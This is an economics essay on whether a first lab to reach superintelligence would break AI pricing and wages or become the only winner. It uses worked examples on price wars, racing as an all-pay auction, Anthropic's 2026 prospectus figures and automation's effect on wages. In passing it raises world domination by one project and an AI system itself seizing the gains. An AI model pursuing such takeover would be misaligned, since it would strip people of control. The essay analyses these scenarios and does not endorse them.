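# If one lab reaches superintelligence first: would the economics of AI break down, and would that lab be the only winner?

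## The two claims and what each would need to be true

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of such systems, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are spending heavily to reach either superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do essentially all the paid work that people do. Many people who build, fund or write about these systems make two predictions about the economy that would follow.

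The breakdown claim is that prices, profits, wages or money itself would lose the role they have now. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave a short version in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). If AGI fully happens, he said, "I can imagine all these ways that it breaks capitalism". The sole-winner claim is that the first lab to reach superintelligence would take all the gains and leave the others with nothing that matters. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who recalls Altman saying that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this would not be okay. (A light cone is the region of space and time that a signal sent from here could ever reach.)

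Either claim could be true without the other, though people often assert them together. Wages could collapse even with a dozen profitable AI suppliers, and one lab could grow enormously rich while prices and wages work much as they do today.

### Basic concepts and a worked example

Suppose that Lab A reaches superintelligence three months before Lab B. Each has spent $100 billion to get there and holds 15% of the world's AI compute, the computing power of the chips that train and run AI models. Other companies and governments hold the remaining 70%. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, but lab leaders do contemplate spending on this scale. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman told Stanford students he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year. At the higher rate, OpenAI would spend $100 billion in two years.

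Labs use training compute to make a model and inference compute to run it, for customers or for their own research. Engineers count both in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A lab pays for training once per model and for inference every time the model runs.

Lab A's $100 billion is therefore a fixed cost, the same whether it sells one hour of AI work or a billion. Its marginal cost is what it pays to supply one more hour, mostly for chips and electricity. Write *F* for the fixed cost, *c* for the marginal cost, *p* for the price of an hour and *q* for the number of hours sold. The lab earns back its investment only if

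(*p* − *c*) × *q* ≥ *F*.

If an hour costs Lab A $1 to supply and it charges $5, it must sell 25 billion hours to recover $100 billion. To do that during its three-month lead, it would need more than 11 million copies of the system working for paying customers around the clock. If the price falls to $1, it recovers none of the $100 billion, however many hours it sells.

Once Lab A has earned back its investment plus a normal return, economists call the rest of that $4 margin rent, meaning income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. Lab A earns it because rivals cannot supply the same thing. Rent is only part of the value the AI creates. If an hour of AI work is worth $50 to a hospital that buys it for $5, the sale creates $49 of value after the $1 cost. Lab A gets $4 and the hospital gets $45.

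Forecasts of vast riches from AGI tend to be about how much value it will create. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, cites the expectation that whoever builds AGI could create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", which leaves open how much of that value the builder keeps. Lovely cites estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that put the worldwide value of AGI between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. Using Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely calculates that the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. That would make it by far the most valuable company in history, but it is about 2.5% of even the lowest worldwide estimate. Korinek's estimates also come from standard economic models, so nobody can consistently cite them as a guide to what AGI would be worth while claiming that such models will have stopped working.

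The last distinction is between a lead in time and a lead in capability. If capability, however it is measured, doubles every *D* months, a lab that leads by *L* months is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. Lab A leads Lab B by three months. If capability doubles every twelve months, Lab A is 1.19 times as capable as Lab B, a difference customers might barely notice. If it doubles every month, Lab A is 8 times as capable.

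### Where the claims come from

Both claims draw on an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first machine of this kind would be the last invention that people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument does not involve rival firms or prices, so it is not by itself a reason to expect one company to end up with everything.

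The idea that old theories would fail also has a history outside economics. As *Is This the Singularity?* recounts, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman machine intelligence would force people to discard their old models of the world. He took the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Neither man described a mechanism by which markets would fail.

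The idea of a single dominant actor comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to permit complete world domination, and then set up a "singleton", a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer depends on how wide the gap between projects becomes, and the factors he thought affect that gap include the spread of ideas, regulation and the seizure of a project's winnings. This argument is about power, and a lab could be the only one making money while falling far short of world domination.

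Grace printed a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling or leasing them widely than by using them alone. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The same reasoning gives roughly 100-fold for a lab that spends $100 billion a year. Assuming capability translates directly into productivity, Lab A's three-month lead would give it a 100-fold advantage only if capability doubled about every two weeks.

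Two statements from OpenAI did much to spread these ideas in business. In 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman on stage how the company planned to make money. He said it had no idea. Merchant's study of AI business models for the AI Now Institute quotes him describing a "soft promise" to investors: once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, "we will ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When the audience laughed, he said he really believed it.

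The other statement is a warning that OpenAI put on its website for investors in its for-profit arm. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes the company as saying it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". NDTV reported this as a warning that AGI may make money obsolete, but OpenAI said only that money's role was uncertain. OpenAI also told investors that they could lose their capital and, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*, that they should think of their investment as a donation. Part of the caution had nothing to do with superintelligence. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for a related company, has a notice that the firm may never make a profit and that its duty to its mission comes before any duty to earn one.

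The promise and the warning sit badly together. An investment return is worth having only if money still buys things.

OpenAI has since moved away from both positions. It used to cap investors' returns. The terms quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy* set the cap for the earliest investors at 100 times their stake, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. In a letter to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". The company completed the change in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes ordinary shares, of which the OpenAI Foundation held 26% at the outset, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The page no longer carries the warning about money, so anyone who cites that warning as OpenAI's considered view is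 citing a text the company has taken down. By June 2026, when OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public, Altman was arguing that AI should not be in the hands of a few companies or governments, as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported. None of this is strong evidence either way. A company that is selling shares has reasons to sound confident about money and to play down monopoly, and the warning may have gone because the legal entity it described was replaced.

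### What a breakdown would require, and what it would do to the winner

The narrowest form of the breakdown claim is that AI becomes so cheap that labs cannot recover what they spent. This requires at least two suppliers whose systems customers treat as interchangeable, with enough chips between them to serve the demand. They then gain by undercutting each other until the price is close to marginal cost. In the example, this can begin when Lab B arrives, three months in. Lab A, which was first, is then selling at $1 an hour with most of its $100 billion still to recover.

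A lab with no competitor is under no such pressure. It can keep charging $5, or $40, and AI then follows the economics of monopoly, which textbooks have covered for well over a century. So a collapse in AI prices and a sole winner cannot both happen for the same product at the same time. The collapse could come first, if a price war ruined the weaker labs and left only one. Both could also happen for different products, with last year's models nearly free and the newest one expensive.

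A wider form of the claim is about wages and demand. It requires that machines replace people in most paid work, and that the income this brings the machines' owners does not return to everyone else through spending, taxes or shareholding. This is compatible with one lab being the only winner, and that lab might even cause the breakdown.

The end of money is harder to reconcile with a sole winner. Money would lose its role if nothing people want were scarce, or if something other than price determined who gets it. Lab A's money would then be worth as little as anyone else's. The lab could win only direct control of chips, energy, land or weapons, so the sole-winner claim would become Bostrom's claim about power. Scarcity shows no sign of ending in AI itself. In the same 2025 letter, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted and had to limit its use. As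 long as chips are scarce, they have to be allocated somehow, and that is usually done by price.

The claim that economists' models will be useless is about what economists can know. An economy can still have working prices and profits even if nobody can forecast it.

### What a sole winner would require

The sole-winner claim is easy to confuse with a claim about countries. When Donald Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026, in a remark that Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* quotes, he was talking about the United States and China. A country can win that contest while its own labs compete each other's profits away. For a single lab to win, some or all of the following have to hold:

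1. Few can afford the compute. Altman was already expecting in 2019, according to Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, that OpenAI's needs would probably break every non-profit record, and Microsoft had just put in $1 billion. Lab A has spent a hundred times that. But so has Lab B, so a high price of entry thins the field without reducing it to one.
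2. The lead grows. Lab A's three months have to become a widening gap in capability, most plausibly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, tells investors in its share prospectus that it will lose to competitors without this, on the reading by Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
3. Rivals cannot copy. Lab B must be unable to close the gap by theft, by finding the same methods itself, or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of Lab A's.
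4. Economic feedback makes the lead last. Lab A's early income has to buy it further advantages, such as more chips, faster than Lab B can match them.
5. The lab captures the gains, and does not pass most of them on to customers, chip makers and other suppliers.
6. Nobody takes the gains away, whether a government, a rival or the AI system itself. A column in Hindustan Times, *AI wars*, describes the labs as facing a bet they lose both ways: if superintelligence fails they are out vast sums, and if it works Washington may insist on monopolising it.

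Not all six are necessary. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes being ahead from having a lead that compounds, and describes three ways this compounding could happen. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI progress. In a "development flywheel", wide use of a model yields data that improve it. In a "hardware moat", income from AI pays for more chips, which bring in more income. This can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely.

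Lab A therefore needs either a growing lead or the economic feedback, but not both. If it relies on a growing lead, rivals must copy slowly relative to how fast capability grows. A rival that stays three months behind is close if capability doubles every year, but far behind if it doubles every week. If Lab A relies on chips instead, rivals can copy its model freely, as long as few of them can afford comparable hardware. Expensive compute is thus essential to the hardware route but only helpful to an intelligence explosion, since Bostrom allowed that a small team might put the last pieces together from published work.

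On every route, the lab must also capture the gains and keep them. A lab can be years ahead and still give most of the value away in low prices, or lose it to a tax or an expropriation. As an invented example, if each of the two routes has an even chance of working, independent of the other, the chance that at least one works is 75%. If Lab A then has an even chance of capturing the gains, and another even chance of keeping them, the chance of a sole winner is about 19%. The real odds would not be independent, because a lab that could outproduce the rest of the world would be harder to expropriate, and governments would have far more reason to try.

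## Testing whether AI prices and lab profits would collapse

### How two equal sellers compete the profit away

Suppose Lab B has caught up and customers cannot tell its system from Lab A's. Both labs charge $5 for an hour of AI work that costs $1 to supply. Customers buy 10 billion hours a quarter, half from each, so each lab makes $20 billion above its running costs. If Lab B then cuts its price to $4.90, Lab A's customers all switch and Lab B makes $39 billion. Lab A makes nothing until it goes even lower. For the same reason, a small cut raises a lab's profit when both charge $4.80, $3 or $1.10. The cuts stop at $1, because a lab that charged less would lose money on every hour and a lab that charged more would sell nothing.

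Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. It takes only two sellers. The $100 billion that each lab spent on development doesn't affect the price, because that money has already been spent whatever the lab charges.

If Lab B's arrival ends the profit in this way, Lab A has one quarter to earn $100 billion above its running costs. At $5 an hour, it needs $125 billion in revenue. That is more than seven times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.96 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). With a lead of a year, Lab A would need about $31 billion a quarter, less than twice Anthropic's figure.

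A lab that expected to enter such a market second would not spend the $100 billion. The threat of a price war can therefore protect the first seller from competition.

A chip shortage is one of several things that can stop the price from falling to cost. If the two labs can supply only 8 billion hours between them and customers want 10 billion at $5 an hour, Lab B gains nothing by charging less, because it has no more hours to sell. The price stays high, though chip makers and data-centre owners may take much of the margin.

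Another is a difference in quality. Suppose an hour of Lab A's work is worth $50 to a hospital and an hour of Lab B's is worth $47. Even if Lab B sells at $1, the hospital does just as well paying Lab A $4. Lab A keeps a margin of $3, the value of its improvement over the next-best system, but earns nothing for the much larger value that both systems provide.

Two labs that face each other month after month may also hold back. Let π be the monthly profit of the whole market at the high price, and let δ be the weight that a lab gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. A lab that undercuts gets π once and then, if its rival retaliates for good, nothing. A lab that holds its price gets π/2 every month. Holding pays if

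(π/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

With *n* labs the condition is δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, or three quarters for four labs. Most firms value next month's profit at far more than half of this month's, so a few sellers can keep prices up without agreeing to. Labs racing towards superintelligence may be an exception, because a lab that expects a rival's next model to make its own obsolete has little future profit to protect.

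### The race as an all-pay auction

Both labs in the example spent their $100 billion, presumably because each hoped to be first. Economists model such a race as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize and every bidder pays its bid.

Take *n* identical labs and a prize worth *V*. No lab can settle on a predictable bid, because a rival could beat it by spending a dollar more. Each lab's spending therefore has to be uncertain from its rivals' point of view. Write *G*(*x*) for the chance that a given rival spends less than *x*. A lab that spends *x* beats all its rivals with probability *G*(*x*)^(*n*−1), so its expected gain is

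*V* × *G*(*x*)^(*n*−1) − *x*.

In equilibrium, a lab's expected profit is the same for every amount it might spend, since otherwise it would drop the worse choices. Competition pushes that profit down to zero, which gives *G*(*x*) = (*x*/*V*)^(1/(*n*−1)). Average spending per lab is then *V*/*n*, so expected total spending equals the prize.

With a $10 trillion prize and four labs, each lab spends $2.5 trillion on average. Half the time a lab spends less than $1.25 trillion, and about one time in five it spends less than the $100 billion in the example. The winner usually makes a large profit, but on average the losers' combined losses are just as large.

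The result depends on strong assumptions: the labs are equally good, know what the prize is worth, can raise any sum, and cannot get any of their money back, and the biggest spender is certain to win. The table changes one feature at a time and keeps the total rewards at $10 trillion.

| Four labs, $10 trillion in total rewards | Average spending per lab | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook case: the winner takes everything | $2.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
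| Chance of winning is proportional to spending | $1.9 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| No lab can raise more than $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $4 trillion |
| First place pays $7 trillion, second place $3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| First place pays $7 trillion, every other lab $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $6 trillion |

A reward for second place does not by itself reduce what labs spend on the race. With four labs, two still get nothing, and in trying to avoid that, the labs spend the value of the second reward as well as the first. Spending falls when the last-placed lab is paid too, because the labs then compete only for the amount above what last place receives. With two labs, second place is last place, so a split of $7 trillion and $3 trillion leaves $4 trillion to compete for. Each lab then spends $2 trillion on average, instead of the $5 trillion it would spend if the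 winner took all $10 trillion.

Less money is also wasted when the prize is worth more to one lab than to its rivals. If it is worth $10 trillion to one lab and $5 trillion to its only rival, the rival often gives up. Total spending averages $3.75 trillion, and the stronger lab can expect to come out $5 trillion ahead.

In all these cases the labs know the size of the prize. If they instead bid as if it were $10 trillion, and it turns out to be one quarter's profit before a price war, the industry loses nearly everything it spends.

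### Graylin's argument that the prize is a mirage

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who studies the economics of AI at Stanford, thinks the labs are making this mistake. Graylin (2026) writes in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that many lab heads and investors expect the first lab to reach AGI to collect roughly the value of all white-collar work, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He says most of them say so only in private. His public evidence is the share prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Because the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on IT and software, Graylin concludes that the rest must be wages. His inference about where SpaceX expects the money to come from is reasonable, but a potential market is an upper limit on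 all sellers' combined sales, and companies quote it without expecting to win all of it.

Graylin compares the labs to Cisco, which made networking equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shares rose 236% in the fourteen months to March 2000, when it became the most valuable company in the world. They then lost more than 85% of their value and did not regain their peak until December 2025. Cisco had been right about the internet, and its revenue kept growing. The comparison is a good warning to anyone buying shares in a boom, but it is weaker evidence that profits will vanish, because Graylin himself says Cisco's net income recovered. Cisco was also more like today's chip makers than like the labs, because it sold the equipment other companies built their services on.

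His case about cheap open-weight models is closer to the price war described above. Anyone may download and run these models' trained parameters, so any number of companies can sell access to them. Labs bill by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. When Graylin wrote, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, roughly thirty times as much. Graylin accepts that the most advanced models will remain better, but he thinks this will not matter because most of the economy needs only intelligence that is cheap and good enough.

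He turned out to be right about usage. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent on the platform. One platform may not be typical, but customers there were evidently willing to pay much more for some work than for other work. The best open models are also not always so cheap. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, a far smaller discount than DeepSeek's.

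Graylin also argues that the gains from AI go to the companies that use it and, through lower prices, to their customers. He cites a study of 51 successful corporate AI projects that he wrote with Elisa Pereira and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The median productivity gain was 71% in projects where the AI worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve the AI's work. The same technology gave very different results in different companies, and Graylin concludes that the lab does not capture the 71% gain.

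That is probably true, but a lab does not need to. If a hospital pays $5 for an hour that is worth $50 to it, the hospital keeps $45 of the value and Lab A earns only $4 above its running cost. Lab A can still recover its investment if it sells enough hours. Graylin's study did not measure what the companies paid for AI, so it does not show whether the labs' share is large enough. The study also included only successful projects, which leaves out customers who paid and gained nothing.

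Graylin's account of falling prices contains a slip. He writes that if AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, a $4 loaf will fall towards $0.40 and bread's dollar contribution to GDP will collapse. But ten loaves at $0.40 bring in $4, the same as one loaf did before. Revenue shrinks only if the price falls by a larger factor than sales grow, as Graylin correctly says later in the essay.

He expects AI to meet that condition eventually, because demand for anything reaches a limit. His example is energy use per person in rich countries, which stopped growing in the 1990s. That was well over a century after the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines would lead people to burn more coal, so the limit on demand for AI may also be a long way off. Human attention limits how many answers people can read, but not how much work AI systems can do unattended. Malik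 Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar whom Yeni Şafak cites, said that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace, but neither man says when that growth will end.

The obvious objection to the whole essay is that the labs' revenue has been growing extremely fast. Graylin himself notes that Anthropic was earning at a rate of $44 billion a year by May 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. He replies that much of this came from a rush to try AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and that the customers have no loyalty. Politics can also take revenue away, as when the US government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February 2026. He also considers some of the industry's money circular, since cloud companies invest in labs that then sign large contracts to rent computing power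 from them.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The table combines the quarterly results in Financial Express, the half-year totals in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The first-quarter figures come from subtraction.

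| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 4.7 | −1.7 | −14.4 |
| April to June | 11.6 | +1.0 | −66.3 |
| July to September | 17.0 | −0.6 | −23.3 |

The net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, about three times revenue, but very little of it was money that Anthropic had spent. CNN Chile attributes $94.3 billion to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares. If a lender puts in $1 billion and the shares it could claim are later worth $3 billion, the company records a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid out no cash. Existing shareholders still bear a cost, because the lender can get shares for less than they are worth. The charge was large because Anthropic's value had risen so much, and it is unrelated to whether the company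 sells AI for more than it costs.

The operating result is a better guide. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, $974 million, and then lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term agreements, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

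So Anthropic's biggest problem that quarter was the price of scarce chips. This is nearly the opposite of a textbook price war, which requires sellers with spare capacity. It does support another of Graylin's points, that the labs' spending drives up one another's costs.

Over the nine months, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $33.2 billion. It manages its chips as a single pool, which it uses both to serve customers and to train new models. Because part of the spending went to training, customers paid more than $1.77 for every dollar of computing used to serve them. Serving customers has other costs too, but a gap this wide makes it unlikely that prices have already fallen to marginal cost.

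The customer figures also count against Graylin's claim that there is no loyalty. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Financial Express puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. But some of that increase may be the rush he describes, and customers who are still increasing their budgets have not yet had to choose which supplier to drop.

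His argument about circular money is stronger, though mainly on the cost side. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it. According to Reuters, as cited in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms. This makes the two companies powerful middlemen, but the revenue isn't fictitious, since the platforms resell Claude to their own customers.

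Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. By that measure, it had about $9 billion of investors' money to recover, far less than Lab A.

Anthropic has much larger obligations ahead. It has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of capacity, nearly all of it computing. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, so it has to grow by more than half to pay for these commitments. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

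Reuters counted at least $518 billion of commitments in the original prospectus, before the amendment raised the total. About 80% of that was under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or that require payment even if it does not use the capacity. This is close to the all-pay auction's assumption that losers do not get their money back, although a lab that fell behind could still use the chips to sell cheaper services or try to sublet them.

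According to the summary of its prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, so it can't rely on its current lead. The stronger claim, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and lawyers use a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic also describes recursive self-improvement as a danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that AI systems could pass on flaws to their successors that are "difficult to detect or remediate".

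Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The shares were priced at $83 and closed at $97.17 that day, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. The closing price valued it at $1.27 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.75 trillion including employees' options and similar claims.

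The larger figure is about 26 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would eventually have to make about $88 billion a year in profit to give its owners a 5% annual return on $1.75 trillion. Its operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 was $4.1 billion, even with items such as pay in shares left out. Buyers at the $1.75 trillion price are clearly not expecting AI profits to collapse, and Graylin's warning about Cisco is aimed at investors like them. They don't have to believe in a sole winner either. A buyer who thought Anthropic would be worth nothing unless it won a $10 trillion prize would be giving it about a one-in-six chance of winning.

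One company's results cannot represent the whole industry. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled in those months relative to OpenAI, so OpenAI's gains may explain some of the slowdown. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, according to Yeni Şafak. The price cut could mean that OpenAI's costs had fallen, that it was giving up margin to win customers, or both. Finding out which would require accounts from OpenAI as detailed as Anthropic's.

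### Why prices fall while bills rise

According to Morningstar figures reported by Yeni Şafak, the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, presumably per million tokens. That is a 97% drop in about 22 months, or a halving roughly every four months. Graylin gives a steeper rate for models of the same quality, with prices falling more than tenfold each year. Both can be right, because the price of a fixed capability follows the cheapest model that can do the job, while an average price also depends on how many customers move to newer, more expensive models.

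Neither rate measures profit. If better software and chips cut the cost of an hour from $1 to 3 cents and the price from $5 to 15 cents, the price has fallen 97%, but the lab still charges five times its cost. It must sell about 33 times as many hours to make the same profit.

Prices for the newest models have fallen much more slowly. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This fits the hospital case, in which a lab earns a margin on its improvement over the next-best system and loses that margin when others catch up. It also means Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to have anything profitable to sell.

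Customers, for their part, want finished work and not tokens. A rough formula for what they pay is

cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking) / chance of success.

Newer systems often reason at length before they answer, and agents may take hundreds of steps and reread their notes at each one, so the number of tokens per task can rise as fast as the price per token falls. Suppose an old model uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million and succeeds one time in five, so a completed task costs 50 cents. A new model uses 500,000 tokens at $1 per million and succeeds four times in five. The price per token has fallen 90%, but a completed task now costs 63 cents.

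If a person also has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the new model becomes the cheaper one, at $6.88 per completed task compared with $25.50 for the old model. AI has therefore become far cheaper when staff time is counted, even though the lab's bill has risen.

Checking costs help explain why customers pay so much more for the best models. Suppose an open model costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time. If checking each attempt costs $5, a completed task costs $10.10 on average. A customer would do just as well paying $3.08 per attempt, about sixty times as much, for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. But if the open model improves to 98% and the leading one to 99%, the customer will pay only about twice as much for the leading one. Lab A could therefore charge a large premium over Lab B only for tasks that Lab B's system still often fails.

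## Testing whether wages, demand and money would stop working as they do now

### Wages when machines can do every task

Every price cut helps the hospital that pays $5 for an hour of AI work but hurts people who sell the same work, because no employer will pay a person $30 for an hour of work that AI does equally well for $5. If AI can do every task, its price caps every wage. Once a price war brings that price down to AI's running cost of $1 an hour, people can earn at most $1 for an equivalent hour of work.

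People always keep a comparative advantage, meaning some kind of work at which they are least far behind. This common reply is correct, but it guarantees only that people have something to do, not that they earn a good wage. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) gives the example of an AI that is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at caring for patients. People should then do the caring, because the AI's lead is larger in coding. If chips are so scarce that an hour of AI time is worth $200 in coding, a human carer, who does a tenth as much caring in an hour as the AI, can earn up to $20. If chips are plentiful and an hour of AI time costs $1, the carer can earn up to 10 cents.

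Scarce chips therefore protect wages for a while. Fortune (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities as saying that companies will not replace people where computing costs more than labour. The firm says replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than companies use now.

Before AI can do everything, it may raise wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which finished goods need many different tasks and machines can do a growing share of them. Write Φ for that share and *k* for the number of machines per worker, where one machine does as much of an automated task as one person. With the degree of substitution between tasks that they use in their simulations, the wage, as a multiple of what one machine earns when the two compete directly, is

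(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/*k* + (1 − Φ)²]²

as long as *k* is above Φ/(1 − Φ). The table shows the result for ten machines per worker.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage (1 = no automation) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

At first, machines make the automated tasks plentiful, so the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck and people earn more for doing them. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks that are left. Once 91% of tasks are automated, the rest no longer occupy everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines, and all workers earn what a machine earns. Wages can fall suddenly. In an example where tasks are harder to substitute for one another, they fall 85% as the share of automated tasks rises from 83% to 91%.

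More machines per worker push wages up, so what happens to wages depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
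| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fast at first, but many hard tasks remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, a collapse leaves wages about 64% below where they began. The economy then grows 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios, but that figure follows directly from assuming that capital produces half its own value every year. The direction of wages is a more robust result, since wages collapse once machines can do every task, however much people save and invest.

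In one of the paper's extensions, if a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. In another, wages can keep growing after machines could have taken over the work, provided society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

Korinek and Suh model an economy with a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines. The household gets richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, so many would have little to live on if wages collapsed.

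### Whether falling wages would destroy demand

People who lose their wages buy less. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published an essay imagining that this would lead to ever more layoffs and an economic crisis by 2028, and share prices fell the week it circulated. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument.

In an example with seven competing firms, a worker at one of them earns $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating it. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through another job or benefits, and would have spent half of the unrecovered $70 on the seven firms' products. Together the firms lose $35 in sales, but the firm that automated the task loses only a seventh of that, $5.

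Each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, or $65, where *s* is the saving, *ℓ* is the lost sales and *N* is the number of firms. All seven firms would make the most profit if they stopped at *s* − *ℓ*, or $35. If the cost of fitting AI rises steadily from $0 for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. Automation then adds $1.63 per task to profits instead of $6.13, and workers' income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%.

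No firm gains by holding back, since its rivals' layoffs cost it sales anyway. For the same reason, a voluntary agreement would not last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales it costs other firms, $30 in this example. A tax on profits would not help, because it takes the same share of profit whatever a firm decides. A universal basic income would support people but not change the incentive to automate. The government could spend the revenue from the new tax on retraining and lower the tax as more people found good jobs.

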